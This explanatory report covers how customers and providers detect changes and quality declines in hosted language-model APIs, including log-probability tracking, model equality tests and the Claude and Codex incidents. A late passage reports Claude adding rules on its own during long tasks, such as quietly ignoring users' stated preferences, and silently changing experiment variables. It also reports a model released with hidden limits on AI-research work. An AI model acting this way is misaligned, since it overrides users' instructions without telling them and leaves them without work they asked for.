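Chen and colleagues replied to this in the revised paper by removing the extra text and running the code again. GPT-4's pass rate then rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, whereas the headline result had been a steep fall. They still considered the extra text a fault, because the prompt had asked for only code and the additions would have broken software that used the output directly. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the study wasn't alleging deliberate degradation. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

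The revised study covers more tasks, and its GPT-4 results point in several directions:

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that passes as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passes after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Multi-step questions, answered through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.1% |
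| Visual puzzles | 24.6% | 27.2% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

Formatting also explains part of the June version's higher score on multi-step questions. The search program required replies in a set format, and in one example the March version found the right answer but phrased it in a way the program couldn't read. In a separate test of following simple instructions, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its score fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version wrote "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]". The last two rows of the table measure quality only if one has decided how often a chatbot should give opinions or answer sensitive questions.

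Counting happy numbers is a harder case for the critics, and it wasn't in the version they reviewed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 10 and then 1. Each of 500 questions asked how many happy numbers lay in a short interval and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 2,163.5 characters in March and 10 in June. In June it mostly answered that there was one happy number. That was correct for about a third of the questions, so always answering "one" would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4's June accuracy of 35.2%.

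This was a serious regression for anyone using that prompt. But without the request to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the June snapshot was no worse at answering directly. It had stopped writing out the steps when asked, and finding out whether it still could would require testing other prompts. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that slightly different prompts would bring the capability back. They had already acknowledged in their critique that this is little comfort to a customer whose prompt has just stopped working.

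### What two dates can't show

Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, had said, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber," according to Gizmodo. He thought people were noticing more of the model's limitations as they used it more. On 20 July OpenAI said that most of its metrics had improved but acknowledged that performance on some tasks might have got worse, which fits the study's mixed results.

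The study compared two labelled versions, so it can't show whether OpenAI altered a model without changing its name, but people still cite it as evidence of such changes. For example, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says the fall from 52% to 10% happened "without any version change" and leaves out the 70% figure.

Two points also cannot establish a trend. A control chart needs a record of how much scores normally vary between versions, and this comparison covered only one change of version. Chen and colleagues did measure the variation between repeated runs by giving the opinion survey to each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Between runs, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, compared with 27% between the two months. That rules out chance as the explanation for that change, but not for every row of the table. For example, the number of working programs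 rose from 26 to 35 out of 50, which is a little under two standard errors if the two results are treated as separate samples.

A change in the average score can also understate how many answers changed. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by 4.5 points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because the June snapshot corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

### Testing only for change

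A customer can detect whether a provider has altered a model by testing whether its answers come from a different distribution than before. This avoids the disputes over scoring and can be far cheaper than grading the answers.

A hosted model can change while its name in the API stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but many customers use a general name that the provider redirects to new models as it releases them. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents, and six have terms of use that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way.

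Even a fixed model can behave differently if the provider changes its safety filters, default settings or hardware. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this version drift, and calls it product drift when the provider replaces or withdraws the model. Either can make an earlier test result obsolete without any sign of it in the result. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that this can happen without deception, because a provider doing routine maintenance may consider the model unchanged.

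One way to check is to compare texts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect completions of the same prompts from two sources, such as an API and a trusted copy of the model, or the same API in two different months. They count the positions at which a pair of completions has the same token (a word or piece of a word) and compute:

distance = average matches within source 1 + average matches within source 2 − 2 × average matches between sources

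If both sources run the same model, completions from different sources resemble each other about as much as completions from the same source do, and the distance is about zero. If pairs within each source match at 12 positions on average but pairs across sources match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The auditor then calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

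In simulations with 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations were hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The researchers then audited 31 endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) from nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

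*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reported weaker results for the test, which usually detected quantization about 5% of the time in experiments on smaller models, hardly better than a random alarm. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software. Such a result is a false alarm for someone checking a seller's honesty, but a developer whose application depends on exact behaviour may want to know about it.

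### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model produces each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, called log-probabilities, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test that uses them to detect changes in a hosted model.

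The tracker sends the single letter "x" as the prompt and requests one token in reply, with its log-probabilities. Although the prompt is unrelated to any real task, it works because most changes to a model alter many of its internal numbers at once, which affects even the reply to "x".

The log-probabilities vary slightly between requests because the servers process requests in batches and use different hardware. The tracker therefore takes N samples from an earlier period and N from a later one, and averages each token's log-probability within each period. An API may return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token can be missing from some samples. The tracker fills each gap with the lowest log-probability in that sample.

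The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods over all n tokens:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ is token i's average in the earlier period and bᵢ is its average in the later one. Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.60 in the earlier period and −0.58, −1.10 and −2.66 in the later one. The absolute differences are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.06, so S = 0.08.

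To find out whether 0.08 is more than noise, the tracker runs a permutation test. It repeatedly shuffles all 2N samples together, splits them into two groups of N and recalculates S. If the model hasn't changed, the real split into earlier and later is no different from a random one. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose S is at least as large as the real one. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.08, p is 0.004, and the tracker reports a change at the usual thresholds.

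The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The alterations included fine-tuning for as little as one step, removing a fraction of the weights, and adding random noise to them. They compared the method with model equality testing and a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The AUC measures how well each method distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

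| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper. Its lead in accuracy over the quiz is less certain because the intervals overlap, but the lead is large for subtle changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the quiz needed one in sixteen to be removed and model equality testing needed one in two. All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which changes the model very little.

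Each test used ten samples per period. At one request an hour, which costs fourteen cents a year, the later group would consist entirely of answers from the changed model ten hours after the change, so the detection delay would be short.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each block of 24 samples with the next and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They didn't use the permutation test to flag changes because testing every endpoint 24 times a day at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 45 false alarms daily.

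Even with such a strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so there may have been slightly fewer separate events. All but three involved open models, whose weights anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no flagged changes.

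Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. The researchers wrote to some of the providers, but xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The accuracy figures from the laboratory don't apply here because the alarm rule was different. The rule used here was probably much less prone to false alarms and less sensitive to small changes.

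The method's main weakness is limited access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and answer it from an unaltered copy of the model.

### Detecting change without log-probabilities

In February 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for log-probabilities by choosing the prompts more carefully. Their method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the two leading tokens have raw scores z₁ and z₂, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is:

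p₁ / p₂ = exp((z₁ − z₂) / T)

When two tokens' scores are tied, the model picks each half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update then puts the first token ahead by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its share rises from 50% to 50.5%, which would take tens of thousands of samples to notice. At 0.01 its share rises to 88%, and at 0.001 the model picks it practically every time. If the first token had already been well ahead, the model would have picked it every time at these low temperatures before and after the update, and the test would not have detected the change.

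The researchers call prompts with such ties border inputs. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round numbers and the scores fluctuate between requests, so near-ties behave like ties. To find border inputs, the tracker sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check collects three new answers per prompt and measures how far the answer frequencies have moved from the reference. If a prompt that used to get either of two tokens now always gets the same one, the model has probably changed.

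On an expanded set of altered models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year of hourly checks. The closest competing method that also uses only the output text, model equality testing at temperature 0, needed $67 to reach 0.88. The researchers found usable border inputs for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. The method fails when a provider hides the start of the model's output, as Amazon did with two models that reason before answering.

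In a field trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, whereas none of the earlier 37 had outside confirmation. It records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model twice the size. *AgentProv* cites an audit of resellers that found much cruder swaps. In that audit, 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check, and some requests for GPT-5 went to the far smaller GLM-4-9B.

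### A change has no direction

None of these methods shows whether quality rose or fell. The log-probability statistic is built from absolute differences, so repairing a fault raises it just as introducing one does. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably cosmetic, because the spelling of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

The size of the distance is also a poor measure of how much quality differs. Gao and colleagues compared different versions of the Llama models on programming problems and found that the distance between two versions accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap and didn't show which was better. Perplexity's version of one model and a heavily quantized copy of the same model both failed more than 90% of the problems, but they were still far apart because Perplexity's wrote incorrect code and the quantized copy wrote gibberish.

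Quality isn't guaranteed when a change detector finds no change, either. A provider could shorten answers at busy times without affecting the first token, which is the only one these cheap trackers check. They also miss concept drift, since the model itself stays the same.

A detector is still useful alongside a quality trendline. If the trendline falls on the day the detector fires, the provider's update is the most likely cause. If it falls and the detector hasn't fired, the team should first check its own prompts, its graders and the mix of incoming questions. The team can also run its expensive quality tests on the day of an alert instead of on a fixed schedule. Constant testing is hard to sustain: one volunteer project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

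The surest remedy is for providers to make versions verifiable. Of the sixteen developers and hosting companies Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. A customer who has recorded the hash can later confirm that the model is bit-for-bit identical to the one it tested.

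## Claude and Codex, 2025 to 2026: declines that users reported before tests showed them

In August 2025, some answers from Anthropic's Claude got worse even though the model's weights stayed the same. A hash, which can show whether weights have changed, would not have helped users. The faults were in the serving system, the software and hardware that run a model and deliver its replies, and users had been complaining for weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation. Complaints also came first with OpenAI's coding agent Codex that autumn and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in spring 2026. In all three cases, the company investigated itself and published the results, most of which outsiders can't check.

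### Claude's serving faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on each. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults.

The longest-running bug was a routing error. On 5 August the system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that accepts much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

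A separate faulty change on 25 August affected the servers that use Google's chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The hardest fault to trace was in the step that picks each token. Claude chooses at random among the most probable candidates, and on Google's chips it found those candidates with a fast shortcut called approximate top-k. For some combinations of settings and batch size, the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until late August, when engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying problem and removed the workaround. The same prompt could then work on one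 request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Engineers confirmed this last fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change that caused it on 4 September. They rolled it back on Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the fault. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began.

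### How a partial fault disappears into the average

A fault that ruins some requests and leaves the rest alone is diluted in an overall score. If a share f of requests meets the fault, the normal pass rate is p, and the system recovers in a share r of the affected tasks that it would otherwise have passed, then:

fall in the average pass rate = f × p × (1 − r)

If the normal pass rate is 60% and every affected request fails (r = 0), a fault in 0.8% of requests lowers the average pass rate by 0.008 × 0.60 = 0.0048, or about half a percentage point. A fault in 16% of requests lowers it by 9.6 points.

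To find out how many test runs it takes to notice, let p₁ be the pass rate before the fault and p₂ the rate after it. A team that compares equal numbers of runs from before and after, tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall needs about this many runs in each period:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates: it is (1.96 + 0.84)².

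| Share of requests affected | Affected tasks rescued by recovery | Fall in pass rate | Runs needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | None | 0.48 points | 164,000 |
| 0.8% | Half | 0.24 points | 655,000 |
| 16% | None | 9.6 points | 420 |
| 16% | Half | 4.8 points | 1,700 |

The formula divides by the square of the fall, so a fault that hits twenty times as many requests takes about 1/400 as many runs to detect. A few hundred runs a day would have been more than enough on 31 August but far too few for most of the month.

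Anthropic found that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error may fix it after the program crashes and then pass the test. The user still waits longer and uses more tokens, but a pass rate doesn't record that. Counting attempts or tokens per finished task might have shown more.

Ten test runs on the wrong servers alone would have been enough to show the decline. If the pass rate there were really 60%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. But the team would have needed to know in advance to measure short requests on long-input servers separately.

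Some users encountered the fault more often than average because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the previous one, so a user who landed on a wrong server was likely to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Even if every request had been routed independently at the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, a user would have had a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted within 44 requests. But on Google's cloud, fewer than one Claude request in 250,000 was misrouted. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory.

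Running more tests would not have helped if the tests bypassed the live routing. Before the incident, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. Afterwards, it promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the one in load balancing. It also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

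Privacy rules also slowed the search. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those users haven't sent in as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures they were trying to reproduce.

### Codex and the missing single cause

Complaints about Codex grew around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched gpt-5-codex, a new model for it. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports for the Codex team that it saw no immediate sign of a problem in its own use of the product or in its top-line metrics. OpenAI still assigned a squad to spend a week thinking up possible causes and testing them one by one.

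The team tested each type of hardware separately and found that some of the older hardware performed slightly worse. It also trained models to predict hour-to-hour user retention from details such as the software version, time of day, hardware and subscription plan. The retention analysis gave some support to the test results, and OpenAI removed the older hardware that had performed worse. Tibo gives no figures for the size of either effect. Retention is a convenient measure because nobody has to grade an answer, but people stop using a coding tool for many reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers.

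The team found a bigger clue in how Codex handles long conversations. When a conversation nearly fills the amount of text the model can take in, Codex has the model summarise it, then continues from the summary in place of the original. OpenAI calls this compaction. In a very long session, the model could be working from a summary of a summary. Tests confirmed that performance dropped as a session had more compactions. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so the average user's results could get worse even if the model and the software stayed the same.

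The investigation also found a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that limits which tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. In one example, Codex began explaining a piece of code in English and finished in Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

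Detecting a fault in 0.25% of sessions from the pass rate would take about 1.7 million runs per period by the formula above, even if all of those sessions failed. Counting the symptom itself would take far fewer. If a healthy system almost never changes language in mid-sentence, a search of 2,000 sessions would find about five cases, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters after its own incident with Thai.

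OpenAI ruled out a longer list of possible causes. It tested successive versions of the Codex program and found no regression; one update had cut token use by about 10% with equal performance. It also found no problem with web search or with two months of prompt changes. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model and found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model, which they judged harmless.

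Tibo concludes that the complaints came from changes in how people used Codex combined with several small problems, not from a single large fault. That is plausible, but the tests that ruled out the suspected causes could have missed small effects, and without the sample sizes we can't tell how small an effect they could detect.

### Claude Code's changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's next investigation concerned a decline in Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected, so a tracker that queried the model directly would not have detected the decline.

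One decline came from a deliberate change. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff. The tests had correctly predicted the direction of the change, but they couldn't measure how much customers would mind.

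The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and quicker. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. From 26 March, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude had less and less record of why it was doing things, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

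The faulty code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automatic test and use by staff. Benchmark tasks that run without an hour's break can't trigger this bug, however many of them a test includes. Staff were unlikely to notice it because many weren't using the public version. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

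The third change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

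The 3% figure is hard to judge because Anthropic gives neither the size of the test nor its margin of error. If the drop was three percentage points from a pass rate of 60%, reliably detecting it with separate samples would take about 4,200 runs of each version. Giving both versions the same tasks can greatly reduce this number, because only the tasks on which their results differ count. If the length limit turned 6% of tasks from passes into failures and 3% from failures into passes, about 780 tasks would be enough. A broad set of tests will also show some drops by chance. Seeing the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and the instruction was easy to remove, so Anthropic had little reason to wait for better evidence.

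InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions stayed in place after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user had written a script to counteract them, and InfoQ takes the script's success as confirmation that the instructions had hurt quality. But the script targeted five suspected problems at once and InfoQ cites no measurements, so its success is weak evidence about any one of them.

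Stella Laurenzo provided stronger outside evidence by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but that the symptoms match the causes Anthropic identified. An audit like this can be done without knowing the right answers to the tasks. However, a change in the kind of work people gave Claude could produce a similar shift, and doing less research doesn't always make the results worse.

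### What complaints can and can't tell a company

Complaints come from people using the real product, including in ways that no test designer thought of. But the number of complaints depends on people's willingness to complain as well as on the product's quality.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 40% of them fail, and one failure in 4,000 leads to a complaint. The company receives about 100 complaints a day, give or take 10. A fault that ruins 0.8% of requests affects 8,000 a day, of which 4,800 would otherwise have succeeded, so it adds roughly one complaint. A fault that ruins 16% adds about 24 complaints a day, which would stand out within a few days. This fits Anthropic's recollection that user reports looked like normal variation in early August 2025 but clearly didn't by the end of the month.

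If nothing breaks but a popular post about the model getting worse doubles the chance that a disappointed user complains, complaints rise from 100 to 200 a day, four times the increase caused by the 16% fault. Complaints also rise as the number of users grows. They can even rise because a model does well. Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?* quotes a user who thought Codex had been good enough that people started giving it harder tasks, then blamed the model when it struggled. OpenAI's data only partly support this. Setups were becoming more complex, with more external tools attached, but turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady.

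Some scepticism about complaints was therefore reasonable. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison wrote on 30 August 2025 that they often turn out to be unfounded. He thought the Claude incident notable because Anthropic had confirmed a real decline, which lasted 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1. But a company that dismisses complaints can lose its customers' trust. By April 2026, some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

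Complaints are more useful when a company records where each one came from. OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. If servers with 5% of the traffic produce 15% of the complaints, a viral post is an unlikely explanation, because it should raise complaints on all servers alike. The comparison can still mislead if those servers handle harder work. With enough reports, a team could run a separate e-process for each group of servers.

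Complaints surged again in November 2026, this time without a confirmed serving fault. Developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that nobody had trained Claude to do this. The company thought some users were seeing "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. In one case, a dating company's founder said Claude had quietly added rules to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences.

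Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, points out that the accusers had published screenshots but no full logs or repeatable experiments. Developers now build models to make decisions without constantly checking with the user, and a user who dislikes an unrequested change may take it for malice. Breunig had seen Claude respond to an offhand remark by silently changing several variables in the next run of an experiment, and had encountered similar problems with GPT and GLM models. Breunig gives little weight to the admissions of error by Claude that some users cited, because a model will usually apologise to an angry user even after doing good work.

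The suspicion had some basis, though. In April 2026 Anthropic had written, "We never intentionally degrade our models." In June it released Claude Fable 5 with hidden measures that made it less effective at some AI-development work. It disclosed them in the model's technical documentation, and apologised after an outcry. For Fable 5.2, the model in use in November, Anthropic said that it had held back certain AI research skills during training, to about the level of an earlier model, and that it did not weaken them further when serving the model. A developer working in those areas might well find Claude disappointing even if the serving system had no faults.

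### Staged rollouts and live monitoring

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic also promised more sensitive tests and better tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy. The Claude Code faults came to light seven months later. Staff had again been testing something different from what customers had, but the faults were in a different layer of software, so they don't show that Anthropic broke those promises. In April 2026, Anthropic said that more of its employees would use the exact public build and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. OpenAI had gone further the previous October by moving all internal use of Codex to the public setup. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on for some users and off for others, and created a permanent team to monitor Codex's performance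 in real use.

Anthropic also promised to release more changes gradually. In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small "canary" group, compares its results with everyone else's and expands the release only if they hold up. A news story or a run of harder questions should affect both groups alike, so this comparison is fairer than comparing this week with last week. If the canary group is 1% of traffic and the company has plenty of results from the other 99%, nearly all the chance error comes from the canary group. The comparison then needs about half as many graded runs as in the table above, or roughly 82,000 to detect a fault in 0.8% of requests and 210 for one in 16%.

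Anthropic was already using canary groups in August 2025, but they are poorly suited to a fault like the routing error, which grew when a routine change interacted with an older mistake elsewhere in the system. A 30-minute canary release also could not have revealed the bug that erased Claude's reasoning, because that bug appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour. Anthropic's April remedies therefore include soak periods, in which a new version runs for a set time before its wider release. Soak periods also delay improvements for customers.

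Other faults appear only under heavy load. On 30 April 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, published an investigation of its GLM-5 models, which SOURCE // NEWS's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises. Users of coding agents had reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters, but engineers couldn't reproduce these faults in standard tests. They succeeded when they imitated the live system and increased the load, though only three to five requests in 10,000 went wrong. At that rate, a team relying on the pass rate in the earlier example would need about 65 million runs per period to detect the problem.

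The main cause was a conflict over memory. The servers store intermediate results in memory so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Under load, the system sometimes reused a piece of that memory before an earlier request had finished writing to it. Zhipu's engineers made the system wait for confirmation that the memory was free, which cut the rate of anomalies by more than two-thirds.

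Zhipu also found a way to detect bad answers while the model was still writing them. To save time, GLM-5 uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. The model accepted unusually few guesses in a row when its output was garbled, and almost all of them when it was stuck repeating itself. Zhipu now stops an answer if it is longer than 128 tokens and the average accepted run is below 1.4 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%. This check doesn't need a grader or a correct answer, but it can't catch mistakes in fluent text. Outsiders such as Marginlab, which tests Claude Code every day, can't see these signals, so they have to judge the finished work.

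## Marginlab's daily test of Claude Code

In January 2026 Marginlab, a group with no ties to the big AI developers, began publishing a daily pass rate for Claude Code. It wanted to catch declines like the ones Anthropic had described the previous September. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an article from spring 2026, explains the set-up. Each day the tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of problems from real software projects. Claude Code edits the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the edit solves the problem. Marginlab plots the pass rate by day, week and month.

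The tracker runs the same program that customers use, so it can detect faults in the model or the software around it. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 quotes Marginlab's policy of always testing the newest release with Anthropic's best model. This policy keeps the test close to what customers have, but the tracker needs a new baseline whenever Anthropic replaces the model.

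### The January alert

At the end of January the tracker showed a statistically significant fall in Claude Code's pass rate. Claude Code, then using Opus 4.5, had passed 54% of 655 runs over the past month, compared with Marginlab's baseline of 58%. In a Hacker News thread about the alert, copied on frontpage, Thariq of the Claude Code team wrote that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. Thariq didn't say what the fault did or how much it lowered quality.

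A two-day fault is a poor explanation for a month's results. At a 58% pass rate, Claude Code would have passed about 380 of the 655 runs, but it passed about 354. The tests on 26, 27 and 28 January made up at most 150 runs, so to account for all 26 missing passes, the fault would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by about 17 points, to 41%. A drop that size should have stood out on the daily chart, but one commenter, antirez, described a small, fluctuating decline. He added that if Anthropic had been switching to a weaker model at busy times, the line should have jumped between two levels.

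The fault may have made an existing decline worse. Part of the decline may also have been chance.

### Margins of error

If a system with a true pass rate p makes n independent runs, 95% of the results will fall within this distance of p:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 58%, the margin is 13.7 points for one day's 50 runs and 3.8 points for 655 runs. The four-point fall was therefore just large enough to count as significant.

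This treats the baseline as exact, although Marginlab must have estimated it from runs too. A commenter called crazygringo pointed out that a test for a change has to allow for the error in both figures. If the baseline comes from n₀ runs and the new figure from n₁, the margin for the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₀ + p(1 − p)/n₁)

With 655 runs on each side, that comes to 5.3 points. Chance alone would then produce a difference of four points or more about one time in seven, so the alert would no longer be significant. For a four-point fall to pass the test, the baseline would need about 5,500 runs, or more than three months of testing at 50 a day. Marginlab's chart started on 8 January, and several commenters asked where its baseline had come from.

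| Period | Runs | Margin if the baseline is exact | Margin if the baseline has as many runs | Tracker's threshold, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.7 points | 19.3 points | 13.8 points |
| One week | 350 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points | 4.8 points |
| January alert | 655 | 3.8 points | 5.3 points | |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 2.3 points |

In spring 2026, the tracker's weekly and monthly thresholds were slightly narrower than even the simpler formula gives. By that formula, the narrower thresholds would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 7% for weekly figures and 8% for monthly ones.

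Checking every day adds to the problem. If nothing changes, thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). The chance of at least one false report of a decline is 53%. The weekly and monthly figures can also produce false alarms. Because these figures overlap from one day to the next, a false alarm in the monthly figure can last for days.

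Dividing the 5% among the 30 tests would fix the false alarms, but a day's pass rate would then have to fall by 22 points to trigger an alert. This threshold is close to Shewhart's three-standard-error limit and is similarly poor at detecting small, lasting declines.

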